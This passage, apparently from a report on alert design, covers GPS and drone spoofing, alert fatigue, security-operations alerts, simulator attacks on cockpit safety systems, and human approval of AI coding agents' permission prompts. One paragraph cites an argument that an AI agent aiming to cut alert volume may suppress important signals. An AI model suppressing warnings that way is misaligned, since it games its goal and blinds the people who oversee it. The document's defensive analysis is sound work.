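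The duplicate makes little practical difference when all the sources agree, but if the radar disagrees, the duplicate turns an even split into a 90% probability for the position reported twice. An opponent who controls the coastal receiver would have two reports counted against the radar's one, and the operator would see a majority for the false position.

Adding receivers wouldn't help, because ten ground stations that pick up the same broadcast all report the same GPS position. Their agreement confirms only that the aircraft sent it. The positions of different aircraft aren't independent either if false signals cover the whole area. On January 5, 2026, Park and colleagues found anomalies in 6 of the 14 aircraft crossing one area near Seoul.

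Whether sources are independent also depends on the kind of manipulation. The radar doesn't use GPS to measure position, so it is a good check on a spoofed aircraft. But if the radar and the coastal receiver send their data through the same server, an intruder on that server could alter both. So the count of independent sources should change with the suspected attack. A warning of spoofing should group reports that rely on satellite signals, while a warning of a network intrusion should group those that passed through the compromised machine.

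Intelligence analysts face the same problem on a larger scale. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, significant evidence for the war came from the fabricated claims of one informant, code-named Curveball. The Admiralty code reserves its highest credibility rating, 1, for information that other sources confirm, so a single report that reaches an analyst by two routes can wrongly be rated 1. Experiments also suggest that analysts with a lot of information are less likely to revise a judgement in light of a source's reliability. Where possible, software should count the independent sources for them.

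Most of the history can stay out of sight until the operator asks for it:

| At a glance | On request |
|---|---|
| Number of independent sources, and their type: "2 SOURCES: GPS, RADAR" | All three reports, with the coastal receiver marked as the origin of two |
| Whether the sources agree | Each source's position and the distance between them |
| Age of the oldest measurement that the count relies on | Time of each measurement and processing step |
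| A failed authentication check | Signer, reason for the failure, and which data the signature covers |
| "ORIGIN UNKNOWN" if the software can't trace a report | NIC, NACp and any source ratings |

C2PA recommends a first level that shows whether a valid record exists. An operator with seconds to spare needs the number of independent sources more than that, because both copies of the coastal report could have valid signatures and still rely on the same GPS position. The NIC and NACp belong in the second column because good values are weak evidence against spoofing, and showing them beside the track could reassure the operator without good reason.

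If the radar disagreed, the line beside the track would change to "GPS AND RADAR DISAGREE: 6 MILES". It should not add that two reports support the GPS position, because those reports share a receiver. An operator could see this in the full record, but might act on the number of reports before opening it.

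## Giving the operator a check and a fallback

An operator who reads "GPS AND RADAR DISAGREE: 6 MILES" still has to find out which position is wrong and carry on without it. If there is no time to check and nothing else to navigate by, the warning changes very little.

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 had this problem on December 25, 2024. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes the flight. The crew were heading for Grozny, in Russia, in dense fog there. They told the controller that they had lost both GPS receivers and asked for headings to an approach that used a radio beacon. They abandoned that approach because it was unstable and asked to try again, but the controller told them to expect a satellite-guided approach. They eventually gave up on Grozny, and a missile hit the aircraft as it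 left the area. It crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people.

The missile caused the crash, so we can't tell from this case how dangerous interference is by itself. But the crew already knew that GPS was unusable, and a better warning wouldn't have helped them land, though a more precise ground-based approach might have.

Other crews had better fallbacks. According to CANSO, air traffic controllers in one region beside a conflict zone filed 2,653 reports of jamming and spoofing in 2024. In 513 of these cases, the aircraft could not navigate by itself, so a controller used radar to give it headings. This evidence is indirect, since nobody seems to have tested the same warning with and without a fallback.

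### The time budget

The time available for a check is

decision window − detection delay − reading time − acting time.

If the check takes longer than this, the operator has to act on the warning alone.

Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud on a satellite-guided approach, one minute before the last point at which the crew can safely climb away. At 140 knots on a normal three-degree path, it loses about 120 feet every ten seconds. The crew can check their position against a radio beacon. These figures are invented for illustration:

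| | Approach, beacon already tuned | Approach, beacon not tuned | Manoeuvre due within seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision window** | 60 s | 60 s | 6 s |
| **Detection delay** | 10 s | 10 s | 2 s |
| **Noticing and reading** | 5 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| **Checking** | 15 s | 40 s | No time |
| **Acting** | 5 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| **Time to spare** | 25 s | None | None |

Tuning the beacon before the approach saves 25 seconds, more than even an instant detector would. Tuning it later may also be harder, because interference can disrupt automatic tuning and leave the crew to do it by hand.

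The margin could easily be smaller. The student pilots tested by Durieux and colleagues took 46.7 seconds on average to respond without a warning. A crew that took as long would have about 3 seconds to spare. Galileo's authentication check has a delay of about 30 seconds, which would use half the window before the crew had anything to read.

When a manoeuvre is due within six seconds, only an automatic response or a rule prepared in advance is fast enough. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, includes such a rule. If pilots in cloud get an alert that the aircraft may not be holding the required navigation accuracy, abandoning the approach without using satellite guidance is "a safe course of action". They don't need to know whether the cause is spoofing, a fault or a false alarm.

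A prepared rule can create a different danger if it doesn't account for the surroundings. In April 2024, according to CANSO, a crew on approach obeyed a terrain alert and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure for abandoning that approach stopped at 2,000 feet. In June, a terrain alert led another aircraft to climb from 37,000 feet towards oncoming traffic 1,000 feet above. It reached 37,400 feet before descending, while controllers warned the crew about the traffic.

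No ground is near 37,000 feet, so a better rule could make an exception for high altitude. Pilots can read their altitude at a glance from a pressure altimeter, which doesn't use satellites. Manufacturers and regulators would have to write the exception, because pilots shouldn't have to work it out during an alert. Controllers would also have to know the rule. In its 2026 guidance, CANSO noted there was still no standard phrase for announcing an emergency climb.

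### Checking a drone's position by camera

Duke University's drone experiments measured how well people can carry out a check while doing other work. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, describes a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. The map shows each drone's reported position, which a spoofer may have falsified, but the drone's camera shows what is really below it. If the two don't match, the drone is probably under attack.

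The 36 participants each completed two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. They also had to steer the drones around hazards and count road junctions in the camera pictures. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds after each attack began, but 7 of the 15 warnings that each person received were false. The participants made 641 attempts to compare the camera view with the map:

| What they compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
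|---|---|---|
| **Road patterns** | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| **Terrain** | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| **Landmarks** | 17.0% | 19.3% |

Training operators to look only at roads would be premature. Comparing roads looks like the best strategy, but differences this large would arise by chance about one time in four, even if every attempt were independent. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, also found no significant difference in correct detection between the strategies they identified.

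Participants made the right decision after 78% of true warnings and 84% of false ones. Before the check, a warning had a 53% chance of being true. If the participant judged that the drone was under attack, that chance rose to about 85%. If the participant judged that it was safe, there was still a 23% chance of an attack. If only 9% of a detector's alarms were true, as in the earlier example, an equally accurate check would raise the probability of attack to about 32%, which is useful but would often leave the operator unsure whether the attack was real.

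People who took longer over their checks tended to be right less often. This doesn't show that hurrying helps, because difficult comparisons probably take longer.

The attacks were also fairly easy to see. Each one turned the drone at least 30 degrees off course, so it soon flew over ground that looked different from the reported position. A spoofer who moved the reported position by half a metre per second would have shifted it only 30 metres after a minute, and the camera view might still have matched the map.

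### Choosing when to ask for a check

Because each check takes attention away from other work, Elfar and colleagues used a game to decide when to ask for one. The drone crosses a map of 100 squares towards a target, and an attacker can bend its path a little at each step, for example by turning a move north into a move northeast or northwest. The drone has no reliable reading of its true position until the operator makes a successful check.

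The check is more likely to succeed when the true and reported places look more different. For each possible check time, software looks for a route that avoids hazards and gives the operator the best chance of success against the worst attack. It can therefore send the drone over places where a false position would be easy to spot. In the example mission, waiting longer generally made a successful check less likely, but checking after six moves kept the detour fairly short.

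The designer limits the operator's workload by capping the number of checks in a mission. In the example, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst attack. A limit of four would reduce the operator's work but remove that guarantee.

Elfar and colleagues left the operator's skill and current workload out of their model, and assumed that repeating a check doesn't change the chance of success. These omissions are serious for a busy control room, because a limit on the number of checks doesn't stop the software from requesting one while the operator is dealing with another drone. Elfar and colleagues also say a lack of trust could make the scheme ineffective, but their model doesn't include trust.

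The model's estimates of success came from a survey in which people rated how similar pairs of places looked, not from the 641 attempts in the simulator. Real checks may be less accurate, particularly under time pressure. In a later test, the researchers showed people pictures of the target and two other places, and asked which of the two was less likely to be confused with the target. Some participants said they had no time to inspect the lower picture and mostly chose the upper one. Their answers showed no clear preference for the places on the safer route, so a check that is too rushed may provide no information.

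### The FAA's procedures

The FAA first published its guide to satellite interference in December 2025 and had heavily revised it by March 2026, according to NBAA (2026). Ryan, in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, reports that the FAA advises crews who suspect spoofing to compare their position with sources that don't use satellites, use an independent clock, and prefer ground-based approaches afterwards. It also advises them to tell the controller immediately and file a written report after landing.

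The crew needs an independent clock because spoofing can change the aircraft's time as well as its position. A wrong time can also break the text link between the crew and the controller, since the ground system may reject messages with the wrong timestamp. The crew should therefore be ready to report by voice. A prompt report lets the controller offer radar headings and helps other crews judge how likely spoofing is in the area.

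Crews also need to keep the suspect input out of the systems that use it. Telling the flight management computer to ignore GPS may not be enough. IFALPA points out that the terrain warning system receives satellite position data directly, and CANSO adds that some weather radars get their position from the terrain system. The map could therefore be right while the terrain alerts and weather picture are still wrong. A good display would list the systems still using the suspect signal.

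A fallback may depend on the same signal too. Radar, for example, may not be an independent check if its clock uses satellite time. In August 2024, every aircraft on one controller's radar screen jumped back to an earlier position for about five seconds, and two aircraft at the edge of the region disappeared. Engineers found that interference had affected three of the five radars, which used satellite time to synchronise their data. They disconnected the radars from satellite time and switched to internal clocks, which they synchronised by hand with another source on the ground.

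The FAA also notes, in its introduction reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), that the effects can outlast the false signal. IFALPA warns that the effects may continue into the aircraft's next flight, and tells crews to record the problem in the technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground. The crew should therefore plan to use the fallback until landing, and carry enough fuel in case they can't use a satellite-guided approach.

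Crews have to prepare much of the check and fallback before departure. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) recommends that they discuss where spoofing may begin and end, which ground beacons will be available, and what they would do if an engine failed in the affected area. *GNSS Interference*, from the pilot training company FlightSafety, also recommends identifying nearby airports in the Minimum Operational Network, which the FAA maintains for use when GPS fails. These preparations shorten the check and the response without requiring a faster detector.

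### Automatic exclusion or human choice

A system could save more time by excluding a suspect input automatically. Many aircraft already choose between position sources automatically, but according to a presentation from UNOOSA (2024), the UN's office for outer space affairs, they use GPS whenever it is available and ignore radio navigation unless GPS fails. A spoofed signal still counts as available, so the aircraft may use it even when its other sources are correct.

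Leaving the choice to the crew is a weak safeguard when they can't recognise or remove the false signal. EASA (2026), the European aviation safety agency, notes that no specific crew alert shows whether interference is jamming or spoofing. According to the FAA's slide set *GPS Interference*, the crew may be unable to identify or "deselect" the false signal.

However, automatic exclusion also removes good data after every false alarm. The Duke results give a rough idea of the trade-off. Out of 100 warnings like those in the experiment, about 53 would be true and 47 false:

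| | Attacks missed after a warning | Sound inputs excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclude automatically after every warning** | 0 | 47 |
| **Let the operator check and decide** | 12 | 7 |

Automatic exclusion would be better if missing an attack was more than about 3.3 times as harmful as losing a sound input. If only 9% of the warnings were true, missing an attack would have to be about 40 times as harmful. This calculation leaves out the time the operator spends checking, and it assumes that the operator would be as accurate with a different mix of true and false warnings.

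The harm of excluding a sound input depends on the fallback. An airliner in cruise with several radio beacons in range loses little by excluding GPS for a few minutes, but one on a satellite-guided approach may have to climb away and try another runway or airport. The system also has to identify which input to exclude, and a disagreement between GPS and a single beacon doesn't show which is wrong.

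A sensible compromise is to exclude the input automatically when the evidence is strong and a tested fallback is already working. The display should show what has changed and make it easy for the operator to restore the input. If either condition is not met, the operator should decide if there is time to check the input, and follow a prepared rule if there isn't.

Weapons need an additional restriction because an air-defence system that excludes a suspect signal identifying an aircraft as friendly could treat the missing signal as a sign that the aircraft is hostile. The system should instead mark the aircraft as unidentified and stop any automatic engagement of it until someone has checked. This could delay a response to a real attack, so commanders would have to decide in advance when to accept that delay.

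### Making the operator check first

Some designs deliberately make it harder to accept a machine's advice, for example by requiring the operator to look at another source first. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx call this "epistemic friction" in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026). They discuss software that asks the user questions, such as whether there is another explanation. They also discuss "defeaters", which give the user reasons to doubt the advice. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the advice, as a warning of manipulation does. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer, such as a radar position that contradicts GPS.

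Jovchevski and colleagues prefer to counter automation bias with rebutting defeaters, which present a contradictory position. This seems right for manipulated inputs too, because it gives the operator something to check and perhaps something to use instead. But their argument is philosophical, and they don't measure how much either method helps or how long it takes. They accept that questions may not suit decisions due within seconds, that users may answer them mechanically, and that too many defeaters could overwhelm people.

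The closest measured evidence is the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. Hurried people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice took longer but followed its wrong advice less often. The experiment didn't make them check a second source.

An older experiment also suggests that less automation can prevent some errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist gave pilots an incorrect instruction to shut down a working engine while the other was on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it shut down the working engine, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The two checklists differed in more than the effort they required, so the study doesn't show what a compulsory check would achieve.

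A compulsory check takes up the operator's time even when it works. Suppose each check takes 15 seconds and one five-minute window in 1,000 contains an attack. Requiring a check in every window would take 5% of the operator's time, or about four hours for each attack. Requiring one only after an alarm would take about three minutes for each attack detected, using the earlier detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. However, checking only after alarms can't catch attacks that the detector misses.

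The timing of the check also matters. During the approach with an untuned beacon, a compulsory check would use all the time the crew had, and a short delay would make them act too late. It would be better to require the comparison before the descent starts. A targeting system could require an analyst to compare a second drone's video before approving a strike, but it should let the analyst reject the strike at once.

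## Keeping the number of warnings bearable

Checking only after an alarm saves little time if alarms arrive every few minutes. Such frequent alarms also cause alert fatigue, a term that covers three processes needing different remedies.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. It can happen even if every warning is true, because the hundredth identical tone attracts less attention than the first. Repeating the signal less often should help, and varying it might also help.

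It is rational to discount warnings that are usually false. A pilot who knows that nine in ten spoofing warnings are false has good reason to finish a more urgent task before checking one. Raising the share of warnings that are true would change that reasoning, but a louder tone would not. A quicker check would reduce the time lost to each false warning.

An operator is overloaded when the warnings take more time than the operator has. Forty accurate warnings an hour, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes to handle. The remedy is fewer warnings or more people. A designer can look for overload by measuring the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the uninvestigated rate.

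There is good evidence that people discount warnings rationally. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people followed alarms without checking more often when more of the alarms were true, and checked more often when the aid was worse. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best as they learned the result of each trial. Operators who rarely get such feedback may discount warnings much less accurately.

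### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a report that became a journal article in 2007, tested how each kind of error changes people's behaviour. Thirty-two students used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some had no aid, and the others heard a voice alert when the aid detected a failure.

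One aid was perfect. Two others were each right in 60% of the 80 trials but made opposite errors. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, and missed no failures. The miss-prone aid gave 8 true alarms and no false ones, but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Time when a true alarm sounded | Student's sensitivity (d′) |
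|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.82 s | No alarms | 3.03 |
| **Perfect** | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| **Miss-prone** | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| **False-alarm-prone** | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since students responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms as fast as they did to the perfect aid's. False alarms made responses to true alarms about four times slower, apparently because students read the gauge before pressing the key. Even so, they wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms.

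Both kinds of error reduced reliance on the aid. Students with the miss-prone aid understandably watched the gauge during silences, at the expense of the joystick task. But students with the false-alarm-prone aid also controlled the ball worse during silences than those with the perfect aid, even though their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole aid, and conclude that they do more damage than misses.

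False alarms may reduce reliance less with a manipulation detector, because it would be silent most of the time. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, so students could nearly always expect one within seconds and had some reason to look at the gauge in advance, a possibility that Dixon and colleagues also raise. Schuler's participants adjusted separately to alarms and to silences, which also suggests that false alarms needn't reduce reliance. The slower response to true alarms is more worrying than the effect on reliance when an operator has little time to decide.

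### The 70% figure

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. This figure can't serve as a minimum standard for warnings of manipulation.

Accuracy counts both correct alarms and correct silences, and when attacks are rare, nearly all of the correct results are silences. If one window in 1,000 contains an attack, the earlier detector with a 95% hit rate is right 99% of the time, but only about 9% of its alarms are true. A detector that never gave an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

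The type of error an aid makes also matters. In the student experiment, both imperfect aids were 60% reliable, but only students with the aid prone to false alarms were significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

Even an aid that is right well over 70% of the time may not help much. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and also stated how certain it was. With a neutral threshold, such an aid is right about 93% of the time. People working with it did little better than the least efficient ways of combining two judgments would predict, because they often disregarded its advice. They also used its help much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's.

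### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when repeated false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) notes that people have partly blamed this effect for some aircraft collisions, but the field study it reports found little sign of it.

The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and their aircraft came too close no more often. Controllers had often acted before the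 alert.

About 53% of these alerts were true, compared with 56% of the alarms from the students' false-alarm-prone aid, so predictive value can't explain why false alarms slowed the students but not the controllers. A better explanation is that keeping aircraft apart is a controller's main job, so the controller is already watching the two aircraft on radar and can judge an alert at a glance. The students had to leave the joystick task and do mental arithmetic. False conflict alerts also tend to involve aircraft that are near each other, so controllers probably see them as cautious rather than faulty.

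All five facilities had false alerts, so if these slowed controllers equally everywhere, comparing the facilities would not reveal it. Response time is also a poor measure of how much a controller trusts an alert when the controller has already acted.

Most operators have to leave another task to check a warning of manipulation, as the students did to check their gauge. The controllers already had their radar in view, so the field study's encouraging results apply mainly to operators who also have an independent source in view.

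### The load on cyber analysts

The best-documented alert problem is probably in security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often gave false positives and 2 disagreed.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and most of those alarms were not detector errors. The people interviewed distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly detects the activity it was written for, but the activity is legitimate. At one company that sold folding tables, each sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

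Benign triggers need a different remedy from detector errors. A more sensitive detector would still flag the same legitimate activity, so the system needs information about what is normal or planned. In navigation, for instance, a detector that reports jamming from an announced military exercise is working correctly, but controllers may already have arranged for the interference.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% came from real attacks and 49% were benign triggers. At 24,000 alerts, spending one minute on each would take 50 analysts a full eight-hour shift, and they would find two or three alerts from real attacks. Rapid7, which sells security software, quotes a 2025 survey in which 73% of organisations named false positives as their top detection challenge, but this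 doesn't measure how many alerts were false.

### Permission prompts from AI agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands for a developer. Many ask for permission before acting, which gives researchers a large, recent record of how people respond to repeated prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts.

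That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked a dangerous command that Anthropic had placed among their prompts in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

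Habituation would produce this decline, but rational discounting could too, because each safe prompt gives the tester another reason to expect the next to be safe. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Following the same testers through a session would rule that out. Whatever the cause, the rate was 17% near the start, so most of the failure came before long repetition could have had much effect.

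People who are careful elsewhere also approve prompts without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Perhaps they had heard of more incidents because they used agents more, but the result suggests that telling people about the danger isn't enough.

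Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. A warning system that learns from operators' responses would therefore soon suppress warnings of real manipulation if it treated each quick dismissal as proof of a false alarm.

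Showing fewer prompts doesn't help users who can't tell what they are approving, so the content of the prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine-looking command but not its effect on the user's files.

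### Reducing the number of warnings

A system can combine all detections with the same cause into a single warning. Permission prompts offer indirect evidence that this helps. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans their agents proposed but only about 3% of individual prompts. People may read one substantial request more carefully than dozens of small ones, though they may also have more reasons to dislike a plan than a command. A simpler approach is to make some prompts unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in prompts when Claude Code could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed area where its actions can do little damage.

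An alarm shouldn't keep sounding for as long as a problem continues. The message should stay on the display, and the sound should return only when the evidence gets stronger, another input becomes suspect or the operator's task changes. No direct test of this rule for manipulation warnings has turned up, so the case for it rests on what is known about habituation.

The designer must also define "change" with slow attacks in mind. Suppose a spoofer moves the GPS position away from the radar position by half a metre per second. If the alarm repeats whenever the gap has grown by 300 metres since the last warning, it will sound every ten minutes. If the software instead compares each reading only with the previous one, the increase will always be too small to trigger the alarm again.

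A warning budget sets the number of warnings an operator should receive in an hour, and the system shows the most important ones first. The best evidence for ranking comes from Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They scored each alert by its severity, its rarity, how irregularly it occurred, how many other alerts were close to it, and how many different rules had raised alerts on the same machine. To test the method on each of eight datasets, they set the weights of these factors using the other seven.

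Uetz and colleagues tested a method of ranking alerts. In one dataset, which had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, compared with an average of 28.6 when ranking by severity alone. In another, the top 10% contained 50 of 51 true alerts, compared with 7.7 under severity ranking. About 95% of the alerts in the first dataset's top 10% were still false, and they did not test whether analysts felt less tired or made better decisions.

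Their best ranking scored each alert partly by using later alerts, which could mean waiting half an hour. Using only earlier alerts reduced ranking performance by 17%. The delay is often acceptable for an analyst working through a queue, but not for a pilot. For urgent decisions, a warning budget is more useful as a design target than as a fixed limit during operation, because a fixed limit would withhold warnings during a large attack, when operators most need them. If a detector regularly exceeds the budget, engineers should improve the detector or the check.

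Another option is to route warnings to someone with more time, but each person may then assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. In 2013, a detection system at the retailer Target found the malware that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Routing can also increase the total number of warnings. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks told the researchers that they forwarded many doubtful alarms because they feared penalties for missing something. A routed warning should therefore have a named owner and return to the sender if nobody accepts it within a set time.

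Finally, an organisation can retire rules whose alarms never prove true. A rule that often raises false alarms can also affect how people respond to other alarms. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges, each with an aid of different reliability, and found signs that people did not judge the two aids separately. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) warns of a similar risk in air traffic control if frequent false conflict alerts share a sound with other alarms. A spoofing detector that often gives false alarms might therefore make crews slower to respond to a terrain alert.

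How many false alarms justify retiring a rule depends on how harmful a missed attack would be. With the cockpit figures, a warning should be true at least 48% of the time. If alarms are independent, five false ones in a row are enough to be 95% confident that a rule falls short of that. If a missed attack is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning needs to be true only 0.2% of the time, and the same confidence takes about 1,500 false alarms in a row. A rule for a rare and deadly attack may therefore be worth keeping even if nobody at the organisation has ever seen it give a true alarm.

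### One shift in a control room

Suppose a control room watches 100 aircraft at a time for eight hours. Its detector checks each aircraft in five-minute windows, with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, which makes 9,600 checks in a shift. During this shift, a spoofer affects 20 aircraft in one area for an hour. Somebody else deceives a single aircraft elsewhere for 15 minutes. The traffic and attacks are invented, and each row of the table adds one step to those above it:

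| What the controller sees | Area attack | Single-aircraft attack | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every detection** | 228 | 3 | 94 | 325 | 71% |
| **One warning per aircraft until something changes** | 20 | 1 | 94 | 115 | 18% |
| **One warning per area** | 1 | 1 | 94 | 96 | 2% |
| **Isolated detections only after a technician confirms them** | 1 | 0.9 | 9.4 | About 11 | 17% |

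Without reduction, the controller would get a warning about every 89 seconds. Removing repeats and grouping aircraft by area cuts this to one every five minutes, but also cuts the share of warnings that are true from 71% to 2%. The share falls because a real attack sets off many detections, so nearly all the repeats were true, while the false alarms were scattered among different aircraft. Grouping therefore helps with habituation and overload but can make rational discounting worse, which a designer who measured only the number of warnings would miss.

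Having a technician check isolated detections would greatly reduce the number of warnings the controller sees. The example assumes this check confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. At two minutes each, the 95 isolated detections would take the technician just over three hours to check. The controller would then see a warning about every 42 minutes.

This would fit a budget of two warnings an hour on average. If the warnings arrived at random, though, about one hour in six would have more than two, and the controller should still get the extra ones. The two-minute check would be too slow for an aircraft on final approach, so a detection there should go straight to the controller, who can tell the crew.

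### What suppression can hide

The control room could cut its warnings much further by warning only when detections involve several aircraft in one area. The controller would then get one warning in the shift, and it would be true. But the system would miss every attack on a single aircraft, even though its warning record would look excellent.

Merging warnings can also hide a second attack. If someone deceives one of the 20 aircraft in the area differently from the rest, its detections are merged into the existing warning. The software should separate an aircraft from its group when its position error clearly differs from the others' in size or direction.

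Suppose also that 30 of the 94 false detections come from one model of receiver. If the room stopped monitoring aircraft with that model, warnings would fall from about 11 to 8 per shift. This would look like an improvement, but those aircraft would have no protection.

Exceptions like this tend to last. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules that many organisations use to detect intrusions. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions to the only rule for a particular attack technique lasted about as long as the others, so maintainers don't seem to have prioritised withdrawing the most dangerous ones.

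Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest this is because a false alarm usually prompts people to review a rule, while an exception stops the alarm and so removes the prompt. Many exceptions are also easy to exploit. An intruder without special privileges could meet the conditions of 64.1% of those that relied on a file's name or location by choosing a suitable file name. The study covers a shared public collection, so exceptions that organisations add to their own systems may last longer or less long.

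Software that manages alerts automatically could add exceptions faster than people can review them. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that an AI agent with the goal of reducing alert volume may suppress noisy signals that matter. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but reducing alert volume is clearly a poor goal because switching off the detector would achieve it.

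Each exception should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, after which the alarm returns unless someone renews the exception. The system should log suppressed detections and let the operator see how many there are. In the control room, an unobtrusive line such as "12 DETECTIONS NOT SHOWN" would let a controller who already had doubts about one aircraft look for it in the log.

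## When the attacker triggers or discredits the warnings

The false alarms described so far came mostly from imperfect detectors. An attacker can also cause them deliberately, and merging or suppressing them then helps the attacker. Once an engineer has written an exception for a warning, or crews have learned to ignore it, the attacker no longer needs to avoid triggering it.

A false warning can help an attacker in two ways. Operators may obey it and abort a safe landing or climb towards other aircraft. They may also stop believing such warnings and ignore them or switch them off, which leaves them unprotected when a real danger appears. A dedicated spoofing warning, like the one Spider's Web reports is under development in Europe, could be especially easy to discredit, because an opponent can trigger it with harmless spoofing. If the receiver detects and rejects a crude counterfeit signal,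 a designer would count the warning as a correct detection, but the crew would remember it as a needless interruption.

### Three attacks on 30 airline pilots

The most direct evidence comes from a simulator experiment at Oxford University. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) reports how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 responded to attacks on three safety systems. Each pilot flew alone, while an experimenter pressed buttons on request and acted as air traffic controller. After a practice flight, the pilots flew the same half-hour route three times, with a different attack each time.

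One attack set off a false terrain alert just before landing. Another made the collision avoidance system, TCAS, react to aircraft that did not exist. TCAS first gives an advisory that traffic is nearby. If the traffic gets closer, TCAS commands the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot must obey within seconds. Pilots can set TCAS to give advisories only, or turn it off by putting it on standby. The third attack falsified the glide path, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and set off no alarm.

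| | False terrain alert | False collision alerts | False glide path |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the pilot received** | "Pull up" at about 500 feet | Up to 10 alerts in one flight | Guidance about 350 feet too high |
| **First response** | 20 of 30 aborted the landing | 29 of 30 obeyed the commands | 26 of 30 aborted the landing |
| **Later response** | 12 switched the system off | 26 reduced the alerts, and 11 of them ended with the system off | 25 of the 26 would not trust the glide path on a second approach |
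| **Said the attack made the flight less safe** | 14 | 28 | 19 |

The pilots who aborted after the terrain alert acted quickly, at an average height of 404 feet, and described the response as automatic. Of the ten who landed anyway, seven had recognised the alert as false, and five said that good weather let them disregard it. The alert sounded again on the second approach, and 11 of the remaining 20 pilots switched the system off. Eight landed with the alert sounding, and one aborted again before switching the system off on the third approach. None of the 12 who switched it off would have trusted it later in the flight. The paper also states that 18 pilots switched it off, but its count of their actions gives 12.

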